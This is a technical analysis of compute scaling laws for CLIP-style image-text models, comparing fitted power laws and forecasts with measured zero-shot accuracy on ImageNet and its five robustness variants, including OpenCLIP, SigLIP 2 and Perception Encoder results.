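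$$E = \beta C^{-\alpha} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ln E = \ln\beta - \alpha \ln C$$

The second form is a straight line in ln C whose steepness is the scaling exponent α and whose height at C = 1 is ln β. With α = 0.13, doubling the compute reduces the error to 91% of its previous value, and using ten times the compute reduces it to 74%.

The frontier depends on which models were tried. At the top of the compute range it consists of single runs, so the fit can't show whether a different model size or learning rate would have done better than ViT-H/14 with the same compute. The comparison curve for OpenAI's own CLIP models is even weaker, because it fits a straight line, which has two free parameters, to only three points, all from models trained for 13 billion samples.

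Error falls faster on some of the five variants than on others, which complicates fitting a curve to their average. Between ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, both trained on 34 billion samples, error fell by 55% on ImageNet-R and by 30% on ImageNet-V2. If each variant followed a power law with its own exponent, the average would not be a power law. It would flatten gradually as the slowest-improving variants made up most of the remaining error. A straight line may still fit well over the range that Cherti and colleagues measured, but it becomes less trustworthy further out.

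### How much the printed formula can bear

Cherti and colleagues give the law E = 11.61·C^−0.13, where E is the average error over the variants and C is training compute in GMAC. For ViT-H/14, which used 6.5 × 10¹² GMAC, the law gives an error of 25.1%, while the measured error was 28.9%.

Most of that discrepancy comes from rounding. An exponent printed as 0.13 could be anything from 0.125 to 0.135, and with C this large, those two values give predicted errors of 29.1% and 21.6%. An exponent of about 0.125 reproduces the measured error almost exactly. Robustness forecasts made with the formula printed on the plot can therefore be off by several percentage points from rounding alone.

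The trouble is that β describes the error at C = 1 GMAC, more than ten orders of magnitude below the smallest model. Taken literally, it means an error of 1,161%. A safer way to write the same line is relative to a model someone has actually measured:

$$E = 28.9\% \times \left(\frac{C}{6.5\times10^{12}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

At a tenth of ViT-H/14's compute, exponents of 0.125 and 0.135 give errors of 38.5% and 39.4%, so rounding the exponent hardly matters. Small mistakes in the compute estimate, C, also have little effect. Sun and colleagues list ViT-H/14 at 32 billion samples rather than 34 billion, but using their figure would change the predicted error by less than 1% of its value.

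The choice of runs is a more serious source of uncertainty. The fitted law in the main ImageNet plot is 5.86·C^−0.11. The supplement to Cherti and colleagues' study has an ImageNet plot restricted to models trained on 13 or 34 billion samples, where the law is 9.66·C^−0.13. Dropping the short runs thus changed the ImageNet exponent by 0.02. The exponents for ImageNet and the robustness average differ by about as much in the main fit, so that difference is weak evidence that the two scale differently.

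### A curve that levels off

A straight line on logarithmic axes has no floor. It predicts that enough compute will bring the error as close to zero as you like, which cannot be right for test sets with wrong labels. It also predicts errors above 100% for tiny models. Nezhurina and colleagues use a formula that avoids both problems:

$$L(C) = A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha} + E$$

Here L is the error and E is the irreducible error, the part that remains however large C becomes. A sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. B keeps the curve near the error of random guessing when C is close to zero. Its effect is negligible once C is much larger than B, so it matters only for very small models.

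For CLIP trained on DataComp-1.4B, an open set of 1.4 billion image-text pairs, the fitted ImageNet values are A = 57.862, α = 0.227 and E = 0.111. The reported B is 18.391, which makes sense only as a natural logarithm. That puts B at about 10⁸ GFLOPs and the error at zero compute at about 100%, close to the 99.9% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The predicted accuracy approaches 88.9% as compute grows. For a ViT-L/14 trained on 12.8 billion samples, the curve predicts an error of about 20%, more than half of it irreducible.

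The α in this formula is not comparable with the exponent of a simple power law, although they share a letter. Once C is much larger than B, the slope on logarithmic axes is

$$-\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln C} \approx \alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

The slope of the CLIP fit is about 0.17 at 10¹⁰ GFLOPs and 0.10 at 2 × 10¹² GFLOPs. Straight lines fitted to different parts of this curve would give different exponents, so Nezhurina and colleagues compare models by the slope at given amounts of compute.

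Fitting a curve with four parameters takes more data than fitting one with two. Nezhurina and colleagues used 15 model configurations and 11 training durations, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples, and tuned the batch size, learning rate and warm-up period for each run. The CLIP frontier on DataComp-1.4B has 25 models and covers almost five orders of magnitude in compute, compared with between two and three for Cherti and colleagues' models.

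The data barely constrain the irreducible error, E. Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the fit with a constant learning rate, which takes much less compute because one run per model size covers every training duration. For openMaMMUT, their open version of a model that learns to write captions as well as match them to images, the estimate of E rose from 7.6% to 19.8%, and α rose from 0.233 to 0.379. Over the range they measured, a curve that falls slowly toward a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly toward a high floor. Constant learning rates produce somewhat worse models, so the fits needn't agree exactly, but errors caused by bad labels shouldn't depend on the learning rate. A floor of 19.8% also implies a maximum accuracy of 80.2%, and their best openMaMMUT model has already reached 80.3%. E is best understood as a fitting parameter that lets the curve bend, not as a measurement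 of how many ImageNet pictures are impossible to classify.

### Testing the curve on models left out of the fit

To test the formula, Nezhurina and colleagues fitted it only to models below a compute threshold and predicted the ImageNet accuracy of larger ones. With a threshold of 2.5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, they predicted 77.3% for a CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on 3.07 billion samples, which scored 78.4%. When they raised the threshold to 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs, the prediction improved to 77.9%, and the typical error of the CLIP predictions fell from 1.3 points to 0.6.

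The test also gives good evidence for the floor, E. With the higher threshold, the formula without E predicted 80.5% for the same ViT-H/14, which was 2.1 points too high. Its prediction for the openMaMMUT version of ViT-H/14 was 3.0 points too high. Both models used less than three times the threshold compute, so the curve without a floor was inaccurate even a short way past the threshold.

Each prediction came with a 95% confidence interval. Nezhurina and colleagues worked out how much the prediction would change with each parameter (the Jacobian, J) and combined this with the estimated uncertainty of the parameters:

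$$\sigma^2 = J^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\,J$$

The interval is the prediction plus or minus σ times a factor of roughly 2, taken from Student's t-distribution.

These intervals are too narrow to use as a range for a new model's score. With the lower threshold, four of the six held-out accuracies were above the interval. With the higher threshold, one of the four was above it, by a tenth of a point. This is probably because the intervals cover uncertainty about where the curve lies, assuming the formula is correct, but not the scatter of individual runs around it. Some intervals extended only about half a point on each side, hardly more than the 0.39-point gap between Cherti and colleagues' two identical runs.

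### Repeated data

Every pass over an image-text pair adds the same amount to training compute, but the model probably learns less from the tenth pass than from the first. If the largest models in a study also repeat their data the most, the shortage of data will flatten the top of the curve, and this will look like a limit on what more compute can achieve.

Cherti and colleagues' results show signs of this. Going from 13 to 34 billion samples multiplies a model's training compute by 2.6. For ViT-L/14, this increase raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points with LAION-400M and 2.1 points with LAION-2B. Average accuracy on the variants rose by 1.4 and 2.9 points, respectively. The extra compute was the same for both datasets, but training on 34 billion samples meant going through LAION-400M more than 80 times and LAION-2B about 15 times. The repetition of LAION-2B may also have reduced the gains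 somewhat.

Nezhurina and colleagues therefore limited their fits to models that had seen at most 3.07 billion samples, which is less than three passes through DataComp-1.4B. This gives a cleaner curve, but it applies only to training with little repetition. A run of 12.8 billion samples on the same set would go through it about nine times, and the curve has no term for repetition. The researchers list a correction for this as future work.

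### Forecasts and outcomes

Both studies also predicted the ImageNet accuracy of training runs larger than any in their scaling experiments. Four of these runs have measured scores, and the predictions for all four were too high.

| Model | Training set | Samples in forecast | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| CLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 80.5% | 80.1% |
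| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1.4B | 12.8 billion | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| openMaMMUT-L/14 | DataComp-1.4B | 12.8 billion | 82.0% | 80.3% |

The power law's forecast for ViT-g/14 was off by 0.6 points, which is slightly worse than guessing that the model would match ViT-H/14, which scored 78.0% with a third less compute. The forecast implied an improvement of 1.1 points over ViT-H/14, and the actual improvement was about 0.5. The curve is so flat near the frontier that a small absolute error is only weak evidence that the power law fits.

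ViT-G/14 came closer to the prediction, but it was not trained the way Cherti and colleagues had assumed. Wortsman (2023), in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, saved compute by dropping half the patches of every image for the first 32 billion samples, after which the model scored 79.07%. Three short additional runs on complete images produced models that scored between 79.2% and 79.45%. Accuracy passed 80% only when Wortsman averaged the weights of these three models, a step that the scaling law does not cover.

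The law fits better once the dropped patches are counted. Cherti and colleagues' published forecasts imply an unrounded exponent of about 0.111. If dropping half the patches roughly halved the compute per sample, that law predicts just under 79% for the first stage, almost exactly the model's score. Dropping patches may also change how much a model learns from each sample, so this match is suggestive at best.

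On DataComp-1.4B, the forecast interval for CLIP was 78.8% to 80.4%, and the measured score of 79.2% fell inside it. The DataComp paper had already reported that score, so the forecast was not blind, but the curve was fitted without this model. The openMaMMUT forecast missed by 1.7 points, and the measured score was far outside the interval of 81.5% to 82.6%.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute openMaMMUT's shortfall to repeated data. This is plausible, because the curve tended to underestimate held-out models with few repetitions and overestimate the two with nine. But the CLIP model repeated the same data just as often and fell only 0.4 points below its prediction, so repetition would have to hurt openMaMMUT about four times as much. That could be true because openMaMMUT also learns to write captions, but they did not test it. Testing it would require a much larger set of unique image-text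 pairs.

Their paper contains another reason to doubt that repeated data explains the gap between the compute-based forecast and the measured result. They also fitted error against samples seen, using the same formula and runs with little repetition. For the compute of openMaMMUT-L/14, the samples-seen curve predicts 79.9%, with an interval of 79.5% to 80.4%. The measured 80.3% is inside that interval, even though the curve makes no allowance for repetition. The two forecasts differ by more than the gap, so the choice of horizontal axis could explain it just as well as repeated data does.

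None of these forecasts concerns robustness. Cherti and colleagues published predictions for ImageNet and for image retrieval, but not for the five variants. Nezhurina and colleagues also fitted their saturating curve to the average over the variants, but they report no held-out test of that fit. So neither study has shown that its robustness curve can predict the accuracy of a model that was not used to fit it.

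Sun and colleagues report the scores of ViT-g/14 and ViT-G/14 on all five variants, so the power law can be roughly checked after the fact. With an exponent of 0.13 and ViT-H/14's measured error as the starting point, the law predicts an average accuracy of 72.7% for ViT-g/14. The measured average is 71.9%, so the gain over ViT-H/14 was only about half the predicted gain, much as it was on ImageNet. For ViT-G/14, the law predicts 74.7% at 34 billion samples, or around 73% after allowing for the dropped patches, and the measured average is 75.4%.

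ViT-G/14 did better than expected, while the other model fell short. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 59.2% with ViT-H/14 to 69.3% with ViT-G/14, which accounts for nearly half of the increase in average accuracy across the test sets. ViT-G/14 also used the average of three sets of weights, so some of its gain may be unrelated to scale.

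## Zero-shot accuracy on the five variants as compute grows

Cherti and colleagues fitted separate power laws to models trained on LAION data and to OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on the private dataset WIT-400M. The LAION models have an exponent of 0.11 on ImageNet and 0.13 on the average over the five variants. For OpenAI's models, the exponents are 0.16 and 0.24.

These numbers are easier to picture as the amount of compute needed to halve the error, which is 2^(1/α) times the starting amount.

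| Training data | Test | Exponent | Error left after doubling compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ImageNet | 0.11 | 93% | about 550 times |
| LAION | Average over the variants | 0.13 | 91% | about 210 times |
| WIT-400M | ImageNet | 0.16 | 90% | about 76 times |
| WIT-400M | Average over the variants | 0.24 | 85% | about 18 times |

Rounding the exponents changes the last column a lot, but not enough to explain the difference between 0.13 and 0.24.

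The choice of models might explain some of the difference in exponents between OpenAI's models and the LAION models. The OpenAI fit uses only ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, each trained for 13 billion samples, while the LAION fit uses the models on the compute frontier. Cherti and colleagues also trained models of the same three sizes on LAION data for 13 billion samples. Fitting only those models gives an exponent on the variants of 0.14 with LAION-400M and 0.15 with LAION-2B, and an exponent on ImageNet of about 0.13 with either set. The difference from OpenAI's models therefore shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03 on ImageNet, but only from 0.11 to about 0.1 on the variants.

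OpenAI's models improved faster on the variants over this range, and Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explain this. But the range is only twelvefold, and the trend may not continue beyond it. Nezhurina and colleagues, using many more models, confirmed that OpenAI's data give a steeper trend than LAION's on ImageNet classification.

On ObjectNet, OpenAI's models gain more from a larger size than the LAION-2B models do. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) lists OpenAI's ViT-B/16 at 55.3% and its ViT-L/14 at 69.9%, a rise of 14.6 points. The LAION-2B models of the same sizes, trained on 34 billion samples, score 56.1% and 65.5%, a rise of 9.4 points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matches the LAION-2B ViT-H/14 on ObjectNet with about a sixth of the training compute.

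### Scores on each variant

These are the zero-shot accuracies, in percent, of the LAION-2B models with the most training at each size:

| Model | Samples seen | Compute (GMAC) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average over the variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 66.5 | 58.2 | 76.5 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 52.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34 billion | 7.0 × 10¹¹ | 70.2 | 62.3 | 80.6 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 38.2 | 58.6 |
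| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 3.0 × 10¹² | 75.2 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 67.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | 13 billion | 3.8 × 10¹² | 76.7 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 69.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | 6.5 × 10¹² | 78.0 | 70.8 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 71.1 |

Accuracy on all five variants rises with each step up in compute. ViT-g/14 is larger than ViT-H/14 but was trained on fewer than half as many samples. Its accuracy falls between that of ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 on every variant, as expected from its total compute.

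The gains vary widely across the five variants. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, accuracy rose by 12.7 points on ImageNet-V2, 12.9 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, 20.9 on ObjectNet, and 33.8 on ImageNet-A. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A together accounted for 59% of the rise in the average, and ImageNet-A alone for 36%. The average over the other three variants rose by 12.8 points, compared with 18.6 over all five.

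The main result about robustness and scale therefore largely reflects ImageNet-A, where adversarial filtering made a rapid rise in accuracy likely.

These models don't show the sharp bend in ImageNet-A accuracy that Taori and colleagues found at 76% ImageNet accuracy for classifiers trained on ImageNet. ViT-B/32 already scores 25.4% on ImageNet-A with 66.5% on ImageNet, and from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, ImageNet-A accuracy rose about three points for each point gained on ImageNet. This fits the idea that a model trained on captions makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50.

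The rise on ImageNet-A is also slowing. Each doubling of compute added about 8.7 points between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, 7.5 between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and 4.8 between ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. The gain on ImageNet-V2 stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 points per doubling at all three steps.

The variants rank differently when measured by the fall in error instead of the rise in accuracy. Fitting a power law between error and compute to the two ends of the series gives a rough exponent for each variant: 0.10 for ImageNet-Sketch, 0.11 for ImageNet-V2, 0.16 for ObjectNet, 0.19 for ImageNet-A and 0.24 for ImageNet-R. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by no more points than on ImageNet-Sketch, but ImageNet-R started with half as much error, so the gain removed a much larger share of it.

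These exponents are useful for ranking the variants, but they are probably too high, because the series starts from a ViT-B/32 well below the compute frontier. Calculated the same way, the exponent for the average is 0.15, compared with 0.13 in the published fit.

### Finer image detail

Some of the compute in this series goes into processing images in more detail. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 both have about 150 million parameters, but ViT-B/16 takes 2.8 times as much compute to run because it divides each image into patches half as wide and so has four times as many to process.

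That change added 12.8 points on ImageNet-A and 7.3 on ObjectNet, but only 2.4 on ImageNet-Sketch. The next step, to the much larger ViT-L/14, added 7.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Finer patches probably helped less on sketches because a sketch usually fills the frame with one simple outline, which coarse patches can capture, while the object in an ImageNet-A or ObjectNet photograph may be small or surrounded by other things.

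Input resolution has a similar effect. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025) lists scores for EVA-18B, a 17.5-billion-parameter encoder, at two image sizes. Going from 224 to 336 pixels added 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.4 on ObjectNet, while accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fell slightly. Tschannen and colleagues report that a SigLIP 2 B/16 model gained 4.2 points on ObjectNet when the image size went from 224 to 512 pixels.

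The fast accuracy growth on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet therefore comes partly from models processing images in more detail. Two models with the same training compute can differ noticeably in accuracy on these sets if one uses larger images or smaller patches.

### Bottlenecks

More compute helps much less when something else is holding the model back. Cherti and colleagues call this a bottleneck, and it is visible in their averages over the five variants, in percent:

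| Model | Samples seen | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3 billion | 38.0 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 billion | 42.2 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 43.0 | 50.1 | 52.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 3 billion | 43.5 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 13 billion | 47.3 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34 billion | 49.3 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 3 billion | 48.3 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
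| ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 52.2 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 54.2 | 65.3 | 67.6 |

The clearest bottleneck is a shortage of unique data. ViT-L/14 averages 54.2% after 34 billion samples from LAION-80M, but 57.5% after only 3 billion samples from LAION-400M. ViT-B/16, a much smaller model, averages 54.9% after 13 billion samples from LAION-400M. Both LAION-400M runs use less than a tenth of the compute of the LAION-80M run.

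Larger models gain more from a larger dataset. With 34 billion samples, replacing LAION-80M with LAION-2B adds 9.5 points for ViT-B/32 and 13.3 for ViT-L/14, which widens ViT-L/14's lead from 11 points to 15.

Short training also limits the gain from a larger dataset. For ViT-L/14, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, a fivefold increase in data, adds nothing after 3 billion training samples, 0.8 points after 13 billion and 2.3 points after 34 billion.

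The same pattern looks stronger for ViT-B/32, but part of the reversal is probably due to changes in the training settings. LAION-2B is 0.1 points worse than LAION-400M after 13 billion samples and 2.4 points better after 34 billion. At 13 billion samples, the LAION-400M run used a batch of about 86,000 pairs, while the LAION-2B run used about 33,000 and half the learning rate. At 34 billion, the LAION-2B run had the large batch and the higher learning rate. In Cherti and colleagues' control experiment, a similar change made a difference of about half a point on ImageNet. Here it worked against LAION-2B in the first comparison and in its favour in the second. The paired ViT-L/14 runs are better evidence because they had nearly identical batch sizes and the same learning rate.

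None of the bottlenecks stops improvement completely. ViT-L/14 still gained 2 points on the variants when training on LAION-80M went from 13 to 34 billion samples, even though that meant repeating the same pictures hundreds of times. This was a small gain for 2.6 times the compute.

### One hundred billion pairs

The OpenCLIP runs can't show whether a shortage of data still matters with sets much larger than LAION-2B. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. They compared the models after each had processed 100 billion samples, so compute was equal and only the amount of repetition differed.

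For the ViT-H/14, the first tenfold increase in unique data cut the ImageNet error from 29.6% to 25.6%, and the second cut it only to 24.9%. Across the established benchmarks, including ImageNet and image retrieval, there was no statistically significant difference between 10 and 100 billion pairs (p = 0.9). More training compute, however, kept improving results on all the tasks tested, even when the model was repeating data.

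These errors are higher than the 22.0% of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. Wang and colleagues attribute this to multilingual data, very light filtering and a training method that skips half of the tokens to save compute. The useful comparison is between their own three datasets.

Together, the two studies suggest that moderate repetition lowers accuracy only slightly. In one, ten passes over 10 billion pairs were nearly as good as one pass over 100 billion, but a hundred passes over 1 billion pairs lowered accuracy by another 4 points. In the OpenCLIP study, ViT-L/14 scored 2.3 points lower on the variants after 85 passes over LAION-400M than after 15 over LAION-2B. The loss seems to become serious somewhere between about ten and a hundred passes, but the studies differ in too many ways to say exactly where.

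Wang and colleagues list none of the five variants among their benchmarks. The closest is Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household items from homes around the world and for which they matched 96 topics to ImageNet classes. Zero-shot error on it fell from 50.0% with 1 billion pairs to 48.6% with 10 billion and 47.4% with 100 billion, so the two tenfold increases reduced error by only 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

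Unique data mattered more for guessing where a picture came from. Given ten examples per region, the ViT-H/14's error on Dollar Street fell from 59.1% with 10 billion pairs to 53.7% with 100 billion. Larger datasets contain more pictures of rare things, but the five variants mostly test common objects with English names, so 100 billion pairs probably wouldn't help much more on the variants than they did on ImageNet.

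### Encoders published in 2025

ViT-H/14's average of 71.1% is now far below the best published scores. In 2025, Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder both averaged more than 86%. All the percentages below except OpenCLIP's come from Bolya and colleagues. CoCa is a Google model from 2022.

| Model | Image size (pixels) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average over the variants |
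|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (2022) | 224 | 78.0 | 70.8 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| CoCa (2022) | 576 | 86.3 | 80.7 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP 2 g (2025) | 384 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 86.5 |
| Perception Encoder G (2025) | 448 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 86.8 |

Bolya and colleagues give 86.6% as Perception Encoder's average robustness. That figure also includes ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which pulls it down slightly.

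The largest SigLIP 2 model has an image encoder with about 1 billion parameters and trained on 40 billion examples drawn from WebLI, Google's private collection of 10 billion images. Multiplying the operations per image-text pair by 40 billion would understate its training compute, because its training also includes writing captions and locating objects, and later filling in masked parts of pictures.

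Perception Encoder G has a 1.9-billion-parameter image encoder and was trained on 86 billion samples from a set of 5.4 billion image-text pairs, which is about 16 passes. Training began with images 98 pixels wide and ended with images 448 pixels wide, so the compute per sample was not constant.

After this training, Bolya and colleagues briefly trained the model on 22 million captioned videos. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and 1.1 on ObjectNet, but did not change on ImageNet-V2. The videos were a tiny addition to 86 billion samples, so at this level a change in the data can raise accuracy as much as adding much more compute.

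Training compute is easier to estimate for a third model, MetaCLIP 2. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept close to OpenAI's original design and trained a ViT-H/14 on 29 billion pairs in more than 300 languages. If its encoders use the same compute per pair as OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, the total is about 5.5 × 10¹² GMAC. The model reached 81.3% on ImageNet, 3.3 points above OpenCLIP's model, with about 15% less estimated compute. A version trained on 13 billion English pairs reached 80.4%. The paper's main comparison gives ImageNet accuracy and averages over 26 and 37 tasks, which can't be broken down into the five variants.

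The SigLIP 2 paper gives separate scores on two of the variants for MetaCLIP, the English-only predecessor of MetaCLIP 2. MetaCLIP's ViT-H/14 scored 74.1% on ImageNet-V2 and 76.5% on ObjectNet after training on 13 billion samples. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 scored 70.8% and 69.7% after 34 billion. MetaCLIP used less than half the compute with the same architecture, yet scored 6.8 points higher on ObjectNet. A single scaling curve through models from different teams would therefore mix the effect of compute with differences in data and training methods.

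Comparisons within one family avoid most of this problem. The four SigLIP 2 models range from 86 million to 1 billion image-encoder parameters. At an image size of 256 pixels, they score 74.5%, 83.0%, 84.8% and 87.1% on ObjectNet, from smallest to largest, and 72.5%, 76.8%, 77.8% and 79.2% on ImageNet-V2. Accuracy rises about twice as much on ObjectNet as on ImageNet-V2, as it did for OpenCLIP. The smallest model had extra training that used a larger model, so the effect of size is probably somewhat bigger than these scores suggest.

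Longer training also continued to improve accuracy. Bolya and colleagues trained a ViT-L/14 in separate runs of roughly 8, 16 and 24 billion samples, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of samples on most of the test sets.

### Which variants are near their ceiling

CoCa had already averaged 85.5% in 2022, and Perception Encoder averaged only 1.3 points more in 2025. The 15-point difference between OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and the 2025 encoders therefore overstates the pace of recent progress.

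CoCa had an advantage over most image-text models because part of its training data came from JFT-3B, an internal Google collection of labelled pictures. Cherti and colleagues cite a finding that 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a matching class in JFT, so CoCa's scores are only loosely "zero-shot". The 2025 models reached the same level without those labels, which is progress, but the highest scores have hardly changed on most of the variants.

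Accuracy on **ImageNet-R** is close to its ceiling. CoCa, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder all score 96.5% or 96.6%, and wrong labels and ambiguous drawings could easily account for much of the remaining error.

**ImageNet-A** also has little room left to measure improvement in the best encoders. A ResNet-50 failed it almost completely, but Perception Encoder scores 92.6%, above the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. The test still separates smaller encoders well. Perception Encoder's smallest model, with 90 million parameters in its image encoder, scores 62.4%.

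Models have more room to improve on **ObjectNet**. The best score is 88.2%, while Barbu and colleagues' annotators scored about 95% on a somewhat easier task. ObjectNet can also be made harder without new images. Perception Encoder's accuracy fell to 79.0% when Bolya and colleagues used all 313 classes instead of the usual 113.

**ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch** are harder to judge. The best models' error rates are by far the highest on these two variants, about 20% and 23%, and have not fallen since 2022. On ImageNet-V2, CoCa scored 80.7% and a 22-billion-parameter Google encoder scored 80.9%, both slightly higher than either of the 2025 models. These differences are within or close to the margin of error.

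Labels probably explain part of the plateau on ImageNet-V2. On ordinary ImageNet, the largest SigLIP 2 model scores 85.0% with the original labels and 88.5% with the corrected ImageNet-ReaL labels. ImageNet-V2, like the original labels, accepts only one answer per picture, so for a similar share of its pictures, an answer marked wrong may be a reasonable description. That would still leave errors on well over 10% of the pictures unexplained. ImageNet-Sketch contains faulty images and requires models to distinguish closely related dog breeds in drawings. It is unknown how high a careful person would score on it.

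Future changes in the five-variant average will depend largely on accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. These two variants account for 66% of Perception Encoder's total error, up from 37% for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. ImageNet-A drove the earlier rise, but perfect accuracy on it would add at most another 1.5 points to the average.

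## Whether robustness gains keep pace with ImageNet accuracy

Cherti and colleagues concluded that, with scale, accuracy on the robustness tests improves at a similar pace to accuracy on ImageNet. At least four reasonable ways to check this give noticeably different results for the same two models. The table compares ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, both trained on 34 billion samples from LAION-2B.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-H/14 | Change |
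|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 66.47% | 77.97% | +11.50 points |
| Average accuracy on the variants | 52.51% | 71.13% | +18.62 points |
| Accuracy gap | 13.96 points | 6.84 points | −7.12 points |
| ImageNet error | 33.53% | 22.03% | −34% |
| Average error on the variants | 47.49% | 28.87% | −39% |
| Right answers per wrong answer, ImageNet | 1.98 | 3.54 | × 1.79 |
| Right answers per wrong answer, variants | 1.11 | 2.46 | × 2.23 |

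Accuracy on the variants rose by 1.6 points for every point gained on ImageNet, halving the gap between them. The relative reductions in error were much closer, at 39% on the variants and 34% on ImageNet.

The last two rows give the odds of a correct answer, and the logit is the logarithm of those odds. A slope of 1 on the logit scale would mean that the odds grew by the same factor on both tests. Here the slope is ln 2.23 / ln 1.79, or 1.38.

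The variants come out ahead on all four measures, but their lead is much larger in points gained (62%) than in the relative fall in error (14%).

### Why the gap shrinks at equal relative progress

Suppose that error follows a power law in compute on both tests, with exponent p on ImageNet (in-distribution, or id) and exponent q on the variants (ood):

$$E_{id} = aC^{-p}, \qquad E_{ood} = bC^{-q}$$

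Solving the first equation for C and substituting the result into the second removes compute:

$$E_{ood} = b\left(\frac{E_{id}}{a}\right)^{q/p}$$

Error on the variants is therefore proportional to ImageNet error raised to the power q/p. If q/p is 1, halving the ImageNet error also halves the error on the variants. If q/p is 1.5, halving the ImageNet error cuts the error on the variants to 35% of its earlier value.

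The accuracy gap G is the difference between the two errors, E_ood − E_id. It changes with compute at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{d\ln C} = p\,E_{id} - q\,E_{ood}$$

so it shrinks whenever q·E_ood is larger than p·E_id. Since error is normally higher on the variants, the gap shrinks even when the two exponents are equal. Take a model that gets 20% of ImageNet and 40% of a variant wrong. If more compute halves both errors, the gap drops from 20 points to 10, but the model still makes twice as many mistakes on the variant.

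Equal relative progress explains 4.8 of the 7.1 points by which the gap narrowed between ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, or two-thirds. If error on the variants had fallen by the same 34% as ImageNet error, it would have gone from 47.5% to 31.2%, and the gap would have shrunk from 13.96 points to 9.2. The other 2.3 points reflect faster progress on the variants. The gap would have stayed at 13.96 points if the exponent on the variants had been 0.085, well below ImageNet's 0.13.

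The other measures follow from the same two power laws. For a small increase in compute, the variants gain (q/p) × (E_ood/E_id) points for each point gained on ImageNet. The slope on the logit scale is (q/p) × (A_id/A_ood), where A is accuracy. If the variants are harder than ImageNet, the error ratio and the accuracy ratio are both greater than 1, so progress on the variants looks faster in points or logits than in relative falls in error.

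The problem also affects comparisons based on the steepness of a fitted curve. Nezhurina and colleagues compare models by how much error falls per unit of compute at three fixed budgets. Their figures for CLIP on ImageNet correspond to drops of roughly 3.4, 2.9 and 2.0 points per doubling of compute at 5 × 10¹⁰, 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. This is a sensible way to compare two models on one test, but it would favour whichever test had more error left to remove if it were used to compare two tests.

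### Results for each variant

A two-point exponent is the slope of a straight line through two models on logarithmic axes:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(E_{B/32}/E_{H/14})}{\ln(C_{H/14}/C_{B/32})}$$

Both models saw the same number of samples, so their compute ratio equals their ratio of operations per sample, 25.8. The denominator is the natural log of that ratio, 3.25. On ImageNet, error fell from 33.53% to 22.03%, a log ratio of 0.42, which gives 0.42/3.25, or 0.13.

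| Test | Points gained | Gap, ViT-B/32 | Gap, ViT-H/14 | Fall in error | Exponent | Logit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5 | – | – | 34% | 0.13 | 1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 30% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12.9 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 28% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| ObjectNet | 20.9 | 17.7 | 8.3 | 41% | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet-A | 33.8 | 41.0 | 18.7 | 45% | 0.19 | 2.50 |
| ImageNet-R | 12.9 | −10.0 | −11.4 | 55% | 0.24 | 1.63 |

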